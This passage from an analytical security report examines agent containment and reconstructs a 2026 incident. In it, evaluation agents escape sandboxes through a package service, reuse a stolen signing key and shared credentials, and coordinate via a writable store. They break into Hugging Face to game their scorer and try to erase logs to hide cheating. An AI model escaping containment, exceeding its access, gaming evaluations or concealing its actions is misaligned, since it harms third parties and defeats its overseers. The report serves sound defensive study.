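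In 13.4 million connections, about 1% of the total, both ends presented the same certificate. Anyone who steals the private key from one end can pose as either. All such incoming connections used certificates from Globus, a file-transfer service. Globus had also given nearly 39,000 client certificates the serial number 00, though an issuer should use each number only once. Lists of cancelled certificates identify them by serial number, so Globus could not use such a list to cancel any of these certificates individually. Its certificates last only 14 days, which limits the harm. By contrast, 7,911 client certificates from various issuers were valid for 27 to 110 years.

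Many client certificates did not name an issuer. The paper reports the figure as 37.84%, but describes it in one place as a share of all connections and in another as a share of outgoing client certificates, so it is only a rough guide.

These findings do not transfer easily to a zoned AI system. The researchers could not see certificates in 41% of all TLS connections because TLS 1.3 encrypts them. They recorded traffic at the edge of the network, so they missed traffic between internal servers, which would include a runtime's calls to a gateway. Roughly nine in ten client certificates came from WebRTC, a technology for calls in web browsers, and were unrelated to workload identity. Observing a certificate in use also does not show what its holder is allowed to do.

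### One company's agents, audited from inside

Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, describes nine AI agents at a healthcare technology company and a design for containing them in four layers:

1. A sandbox called gVisor intercepts the agent's requests to the operating system, so that a hijacked agent cannot easily reach the machine beneath it.
2. A separate proxy holds the agent's keys and adds them to outgoing requests. An intruder in the agent can send requests through the proxy but cannot copy the keys.
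3. A network rule blocks every outside destination that is not on the agent's list.
4. Labels in the prompt identify the sender and mark outside text as untrusted. Maiti considers this the weakest layer, because it works only if the model follows the labels.

On 11 March 2026, another AI agent, with administrator access to all nine machines, scanned them for exposed keys and unsafe settings. It reported four serious problems on three machines. One machine had 12 keys in a file that runs at login, another had an AWS key in the same kind of file, and two had configuration files that held the agents' credentials and could be read by any program on the machine. The other six machines had only minor problems or none.

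The company fixed all four on the same day by removing the keys from the login files and restricting access to the configuration files. It kept backups of the login files, and the paper does not mention replacing the keys, so any copies already made may have continued to work. Less serious findings, including files with tokens on two machines, were still open.

The audit did not test the four layers. The paper's summary presents them as deployed, but a later passage calls them the target of a migration, and in March the agents were still running on ordinary virtual machines. The audit is good evidence that the company needed the second layer, but not that it works. The dated steps span 36 days, although the paper refers to a 90-day deployment.

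Maiti, who worked for the company, designed the layers and also judged how well they covered known attacks. No outsider checked the result. The paper claims to cover nine of eleven cases from an earlier study of agent failures, but its table shows full countermeasures for only eight, and these were matched to the cases on paper without running the attacks. The unflattering findings, such as exposed keys, are more credible than the claim of coverage because the company had little reason to invent them.

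The auditing agent also had more power than an assessor should have. It could repair what it inspected and configure audit logging, although it could not alter the cloud provider's log of the agent's actions. Maiti recognises that the agent was the most valuable target in the fleet and suggests separating scanning from repair.

### What practitioners say about trusting models

For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, in fields including telecommunications, defence, banking and government. They identify four ways organisations establish trust in systems that use generative AI. One is containment, which limits what the AI can affect, and the others are operational, engineering and statistical.

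One practitioner at a software-services firm compared generative AI to "a genius junior engineer" whose work needs constant checking. That implies distrust of the output, but people can check every answer and still give the model wide access. At a national ministry, 94% of staff used generative AI daily while the policies for it were still being written. The study's description of the model as an "inherently untrusted element" comes from its review of earlier research, not from an interview. The 18 interviews cannot show how common any approach is, because the researchers chose participants for variety. The researchers also relied on what participants said about their systems and did not inspect the systems themselves.

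### Audit stores, assessor access and forwarded permissions

None of these surveys examined whether companies keep append-only audit stores or give outside assessors independent access. Maiti comes closest on logging and reports that the first two versions of the company's machines had no audit logs. The third version recorded network connections, which show that an agent contacted a service but not which patient's record it read.

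To fill this gap, a researcher would have to examine a company's retention settings and how it manages signing keys and assessors' accounts. Scanning the internet would not be enough, because a well-run audit store is invisible from outside.

Forwarded permissions are similarly hard to survey. A scan can show that a server requires a token, but not how many folders the token opens or whether the next service receives one with broader access. A company could measure this by sampling real requests and comparing the rights of the employee who made each request with the permissions each service used.

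## What the incident reports of 2026 show

An investigation after a break-in can sometimes show how permissions spread between a company's internal services, which a scan from outside doesn't show. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. OpenAI's August technical report describes network rules, credentials, alerts and logs under attack from inside the runtime zone.

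The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. They worked in containers with no direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that block such work in its public products to measure the models' full ability. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

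Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces Hugging Face's summary, which also lists five customer datasets and describes the intrusion as an attempt to cheat the evaluation by finding its solutions. METR, a research group that examined the agents' behaviour with OpenAI's cooperation, concluded in August that they mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a better score.

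Both companies had reasons to present themselves well. In the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), the computer scientist James Mickens calls the developers' explanations plausible but says the public lacks the details to verify them. The case is still better documented than most, because the attacker's host and the victim each investigated it and found the same stolen credentials.

### A permitted service with more access than its callers

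The agents needed software packages, which OpenAI supplied through an internal copy of JFrog's Artifactory. This service fetched packages from outside so that the containers didn't have to. A default-deny matrix would list the service's outside access as one permitted crossing. But flaws in the service let agents choose where its outbound requests went. This made it a confused deputy, because it used its own network access for callers who had none.

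On 9 July, an agent that had taken control of its own virtual machine tried to connect directly to the internet, and OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then got out through the package service. This supports Anthropic's preference for omitting network paths rather than guarding them.

A matrix of direct paths can therefore understate what a caller can reach. If *D*(*x*) is the set of systems that *x* may call directly, then in the worst case

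*reach*(*x*) = *D*(*x*) ∪ *reach*(*y*) for every *y* in *D*(*x*)

The worst case is when the caller can get every service along the way to act for it. In the document assistant, no crossing leads from the runtime to the internet. If the gateway could open web links it found in contracts, the runtime would gain an internet path that is not listed in the matrix. The designer has to trace where each crossing leads and limit what the service at the far end will do for that caller.

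Fixing individual flaws protected OpenAI only briefly. It rebuilt the service on 6 July and blocked the weaknesses it knew about, and the cyber evaluations did not restart until 7 July. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, but another succeeded about 35 hours later.

### One credential for many workloads

OpenAI had given many workloads the same credential for the package service, so it could not tell from the credential which run had sent a request. A separate workload identity for each run would have let OpenAI trace the requests more easily and cut off one run without stopping the others. It would probably not have prevented the escape, because an agent with its own identity could have exploited the same flaws.

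The shared credential was meant to grant little authority, but in late June a flaw in how the service renewed tokens let agents turn it into an administrator's credential. The service should have enforced attenuation at renewal, so that a new token never permitted more than the one it replaced.

OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads after the outage in early July, but the rebuilt service issued one-year tokens to callers that had not identified themselves. Later attempts to obtain administrator rights failed until agents found another flaw on 13 July.

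Outside OpenAI, the agents used bearer tokens heavily. One agent found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset and shared them with the others. The agents probably couldn't have used sender-constrained tokens, though this protection would have been weaker once the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's own machines.

### A package store that became a message board

The agents only needed to read packages from the service, but they could also write to it. In May, one agent left a note there asking for a missing file. Others found such notes and began to answer them, which turned the service into a message board. Agents set up a new board within three days of the rebuild. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files,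 and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Communication of this kind weakens layered defences. Suppose that 1,200 agents each try once to break through two layers, and that each attempt on a layer has a one in 1,000 chance of success. An isolated agent has to get through both by itself, so the chance that at least one agent succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.001²)¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.12%

If the agents share what they learn, a single success at the first layer lets all of them try the second:

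(1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰)² ≈ 49%

Real attempts are not independent or equally likely to succeed, so these figures only illustrate the effect. They do suggest that separating agents within the runtime zone can matter as much as the zone's outer boundary.

Making the store read-only for agents is an easy but partial fix. In *deepy's shortform*, the forum commenter deepy notes that such services are supposed to be read-only anyway and thinks good design should easily prevent or mitigate their use for coordination. Someone still has to find every place where a caller can leave text, including places not designed for messages.

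### Signing keys within reach

On 13 July, agents gained the ability to run commands inside the package service. The key used to sign the service's administrator tokens was accessible there, so they copied it and signed their own tokens, which the service accepted as genuine. Even careful scope rules don't help at this point, because whoever holds the key can write any scope into a token.

Six days later, agents using a different model found the stolen key, which still worked, among files that the earlier agents had left in the service. Hugging Face had a similar weakness. An agent used signing material from the company's production systems to forge a token and download a private file from a user's account.

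It is safer to keep the signing key in a separate service or hardware module that signs tokens and never releases the key. An intruder might still obtain tokens from the signer while he had access, but he could not take the key, and the signer could keep its own log of each request.

On 19 July, the agents also read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI now advises organisations to expect attacks on the systems that enforce and monitor their rules.

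### Alerts that did not stop the run

OpenAI staff noticed several problems before the break-in. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. Agents first ran commands at Hugging Face two weeks later.

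Heavy agent traffic then took the package service down on 4 July. Responders found an unauthorised account and signs that someone had gained administrator control, yet OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations three days after the outage. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance.

Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, gives a harsher account in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, writing that the security team acted only when the service crashed, and then rebuilt it without patching a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. OpenAI's report confirms that agents used a recent, publicly known kernel flaw on 19 July.

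Better detection alone would not have solved this problem. Alderson, in *ai safety vs security*, argues that both OpenAI and Anthropic were struggling with false alarms, and quotes Anthropic's admission that human reviewers had dismissed flagged training environments as false positives. Ge's laboratory test of a language-model judge pointed to the same problem. People who receive mostly false alarms learn to dismiss alarms, so it matters what happens by default when they are unsure.

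The intruders moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. One of the first improvements listed in the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is a change that pages a responder within minutes of a serious signal, on any day of the week.

### Which credentials limited the damage at Hugging Face

How far the agents got at Hugging Face depended largely on what each stolen credential allowed. One agent obtained a temporary credential for a single worker machine, which let it read information about that machine and its workload. When the agent requested wider lists or stored secrets, the cluster denied the requests. The agent had already broken into the machine, so only the credential's narrow scope stopped it.

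Another credential gave much wider access. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that several clusters accepted this shared credential and that a provisioning error had given it administrator rights. OpenAI's report supports the claim that the credential worked across clusters. According to that report, an agent used a secret from Hugging Face's access-management tool to list about 54 cluster destinations, and the agents later had administrative or host-level access in several clusters.

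The two accounts differ in some details. OpenAI describes the first access through this credential as read-only, and one of its summaries lists administrator-level access to one cluster and the creation of a privileged workload in another. Only Hugging Face reports the provisioning error, though it is the party in a position to know. The agents went from their first commands on one worker to control over several clusters in less than 13 hours. Separate credentials would have forced them to break into each cluster in turn.

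Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports 84 refused operations and one successful read of an object that held 136 keys. The refusals show that some of the rules worked, but their number is a poor measure of safety because an intruder needs only one overly broad permission to succeed.

Network location gave less protection than the narrow credential did. The agents used stolen credentials to connect an outside machine to Hugging Face's private network and got past network-level protections around the company's source code. Zero trust is meant to prevent the mistake of trusting a machine because of its network location.

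The agents took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base for their attack. Modal says that its platform and the isolation between its customers were not compromised.

### The records that allowed a reconstruction

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gives a detailed timeline of the intrusion. According to a passage quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, investigators recovered about 17,600 actions spanning four and a half days and grouped them into some 6,280 clusters. The evidence came from Hugging Face's own logs and from logs the agents left on the machine they used as an outside base.

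SC Media's sponsored article *Dead drops in public* describes a threat-monitoring service that independently found some of the same material. The service had catalogued 544 objects from two public repositories where the agents stored files, and retrieved 510 of them. The uploads cover less than nine hours, or roughly 8%, of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours.

OpenAI's investigation used the agents' written reasoning, files in an outside account that the agents had used, and the package service's storage, which OpenAI had preserved after the outage. Neither OpenAI's report nor Hugging Face's first disclosure describes any of these records as write-once. The investigation therefore depended on what the agents had failed to remove, and Willison (2026), a programmer who summarised the timeline, lists cleaning up among their activities.

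During testing and training, models tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from the automated graders. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. This is direct, though self-reported, evidence for keeping records where the agent that produces them cannot reach them.

Hugging Face and OpenAI needed each other's records to work out what had happened. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* also recounts that OpenAI did not report credentials from its own investigation until 20 July, when it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced some of them.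 If a crossing joins two organisations, each needs a log that the other can compare with its own.

Hugging Face's investigators first sent the attack logs to commercial models, but safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators then ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on their own servers. An assessor who relies on a model provider for analysis could lose that help during an investigation, and would also have to send the provider any credentials in the logs.

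### Harm without an escape

In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported incidents from its own tests of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Harvard Gazette, agents had created fake online personas to gain improper access to real people and companies. An agent can do this without exploiting a software flaw if it has more access than its task requires, such as the ability to browse the web, open accounts and send messages.

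CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, gives a smaller example of an agent that handled gym reservations. The agent had permission to call the booking service, but nobody had limited whose reservation it could act on. In CoSAI's terms, sandboxing determines whether an agent can reach a resource, while bounded authority determines what it may do there. CoSAI recommends attenuation and tying each action to a person, an operation, a resource and a condition. The document assistant would still need the gateway to check the employee's rights, even if the sandbox around its runtime were perfect.

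Anthropic's incidents had a different cause. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 30 July) reported that three of the company's models had broken into real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. A malicious package published by one model ran on 15 systems. According to the Harvard Gazette, Anthropic blamed human error involving an evaluation partner.

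The failed boundary in those cases lay between two organisations and around the test itself. When one company supplies the model and another helps to run the test, each may assume the other has closed the internet connection. A written matrix would assign responsibility for that crossing. The test program could also try to contact a harmless outside address before every run, and start only if it got no answer. This simple check would catch many configuration errors, but it could not find an indirect route like the one through OpenAI's package service.

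### What the developers changed

OpenAI's report sets out a plan that covers containment, monitoring, training and incident response. Much of it was still under way in August:

| Weakness in July | OpenAI's response | State in August |
|---|---|---|
| A permitted service gave agents a route to the internet | Removed the package service from the research containers; banned direct and indirect internet access for high-risk workloads, apart from a service that supplies stored copies of web content | Service removed; wider network limits under way |
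| Many workloads shared a credential | Removed it from new workloads | Done in early July; the plan does not describe a replacement identity for each workload |
| Agents could write to a shared service | Isolates, restricts or replaces the services that remain | Under way |
| A signing key was within agents' reach | Started a full rebuild of the affected cluster | No specific measure for signing keys in the plan |
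| Agents took control of the host machine | Requires sandboxes based on virtual machines, with two independent layers of network isolation | Sandbox requirement in force |
| Responders let a flagged run continue | Expects teams to pause a run unless they can show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false | Rule announced; automatic shutdown in development |

The exception in the first row is for OpenAI's web-content service, which was one of the routes agents used in May to reach the internet and write to Hugging Face. In future, the service will apparently give high-risk workloads only stored copies and allow live requests only from other workloads approved case by case. That would close the old route as long as the service never fetches anything new for a high-risk workload.

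The 30-minute rule is probably the most useful change in the plan, because a tired responder no longer has to justify stopping an expensive run. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so a pause should come within about an hour. That would have been fast enough to interrupt the 13-hour spread through Hugging Face's clusters. False alarms will now take up researchers' time, and the rule will last only if managers accept that.

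Anthropic announced its response on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These pauses prevent further incidents while they last, but preventing incidents after the evaluations restart requires a redesign.

The evidence that the changes work comes mostly from OpenAI. It says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI also says hindsight has made it better at recognising this behaviour, and a monitor that catches a known incident may miss the next one. In other experiments, the instructions and tools from OpenAI's products made models over 100 times less likely to attack the test infrastructure. This is encouraging for customers, but less so for cyber evaluations in which OpenAI deliberately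 omits such safeguards.

CrowdStrike, a security company, helped OpenAI validate its main findings, and METR and Redwood Research reviewed the models' behaviour. However, the report describes tests of the new containment by OpenAI's own models and security teams, and names no outside tester.

Green reports that in September OpenAI paused further training runs of its latest internal model after an agent used DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, to contact an outside chatbot. The agent had again found a way out through a supporting service. Either the new isolation already covered that run and had a serious gap, or OpenAI was still training a capable model without it a month after publishing the plan.

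### Whether sandboxing is enough

Green says his essay tries to weigh other people's arguments about whether sandboxing can contain such agents. The July incident offers strong support for the view that it can. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026), a security engineer's analysis, calls the incident a classic failure of isolation, because every agent could reach one shared component that had network access. Browser developers have long assumed that attackers will eventually break a sandbox, so they limit what a broken one exposes. In Horatau's view, OpenAI put models trained to find flaws into an environment that nobody had designed for hostile code.

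On this view, the incident is weak evidence of what a good sandbox could do. Several of the failures were ordinary, including the shared credential, the unpatched kernel and the alert that nobody acted on. The chief executive of Coder, a software vendor, argues in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* that events would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox. deepy describes one such arrangement, in which supporting services have no internet connection and an agent must break out of both a protected process and the virtual machine around it. Breaking out of both should be much harder than finding a bug in a proxy.

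Buyers have no accepted way to identify a good sandbox. The TechRadar article describes a draft scheme from March 2026 that scores seven layers separately, from the isolation of the computation up to audit. Each layer scores from 0 (no enforcement) to 4 (a limit built into the structure). A limit that a program can ignore scores 1, and one that the operating system's kernel enforces irreversibly scores 3. Separate scores make sense because OpenAI's sandboxes blocked direct connections well but handled credentials badly. But the scheme rates a single sandbox, so it doesn't cover the service that failed in July, which all the sandboxes shared.

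One argument against relying on sandboxes is the agents' skill at finding flaws, including several that the software's maker did not know about. Willison concludes that the best models, without extra guardrails, will find an exploit if one exists. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, endorses a test whose author concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine exposes too much code to contain a capable agent. Agents can also try many routes quickly. In a passage Willison quotes, Hugging Face says that attacks at machine speed make ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders.

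A stronger objection is that agents need some access to be useful and can do harm with it, even if the sandbox has no flaws. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that its coding agent may change files in a project even when it has no network access. If the user's own software later runs one of those files, any harmful code in it will run outside the sandbox. OpenAI therefore also trains the model to use its access as the user intends.

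Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, written before the July incidents, separates the likelihood of a failure from the damage it could do. According to Anthropic, training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the potential damage grows as agents gain more access. Claude now routinely has enough access to take down an internal Anthropic service, a level of access the company would have refused to consider a year earlier. If failures become ten times rarer but each does ten times the damage, the expected loss stays the same.

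deepy raises a worry about priorities. If a company pauses only until its security improves, better sandboxes may let it resume work on more capable models before it understands why the current ones misbehave. OpenAI's plan does include new training against this behaviour, so it has not treated the incident as a security problem alone. The worry applies more to the conditions for ending a pause, which a company may find easier to define for a firewall than for a model's intentions.

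The two sides are partly answering different questions. The engineers' case is persuasive for a test like ExploitGym, which needs no live connection to anyone. OpenAI could supply the packages in advance, give each run its own copy and remove the shared service. An agent that answers customers or changes production code cannot work under those limits. Its safety depends much more on how tightly each service restricts what the agent may do, and on whether the model misuses the access it still has.
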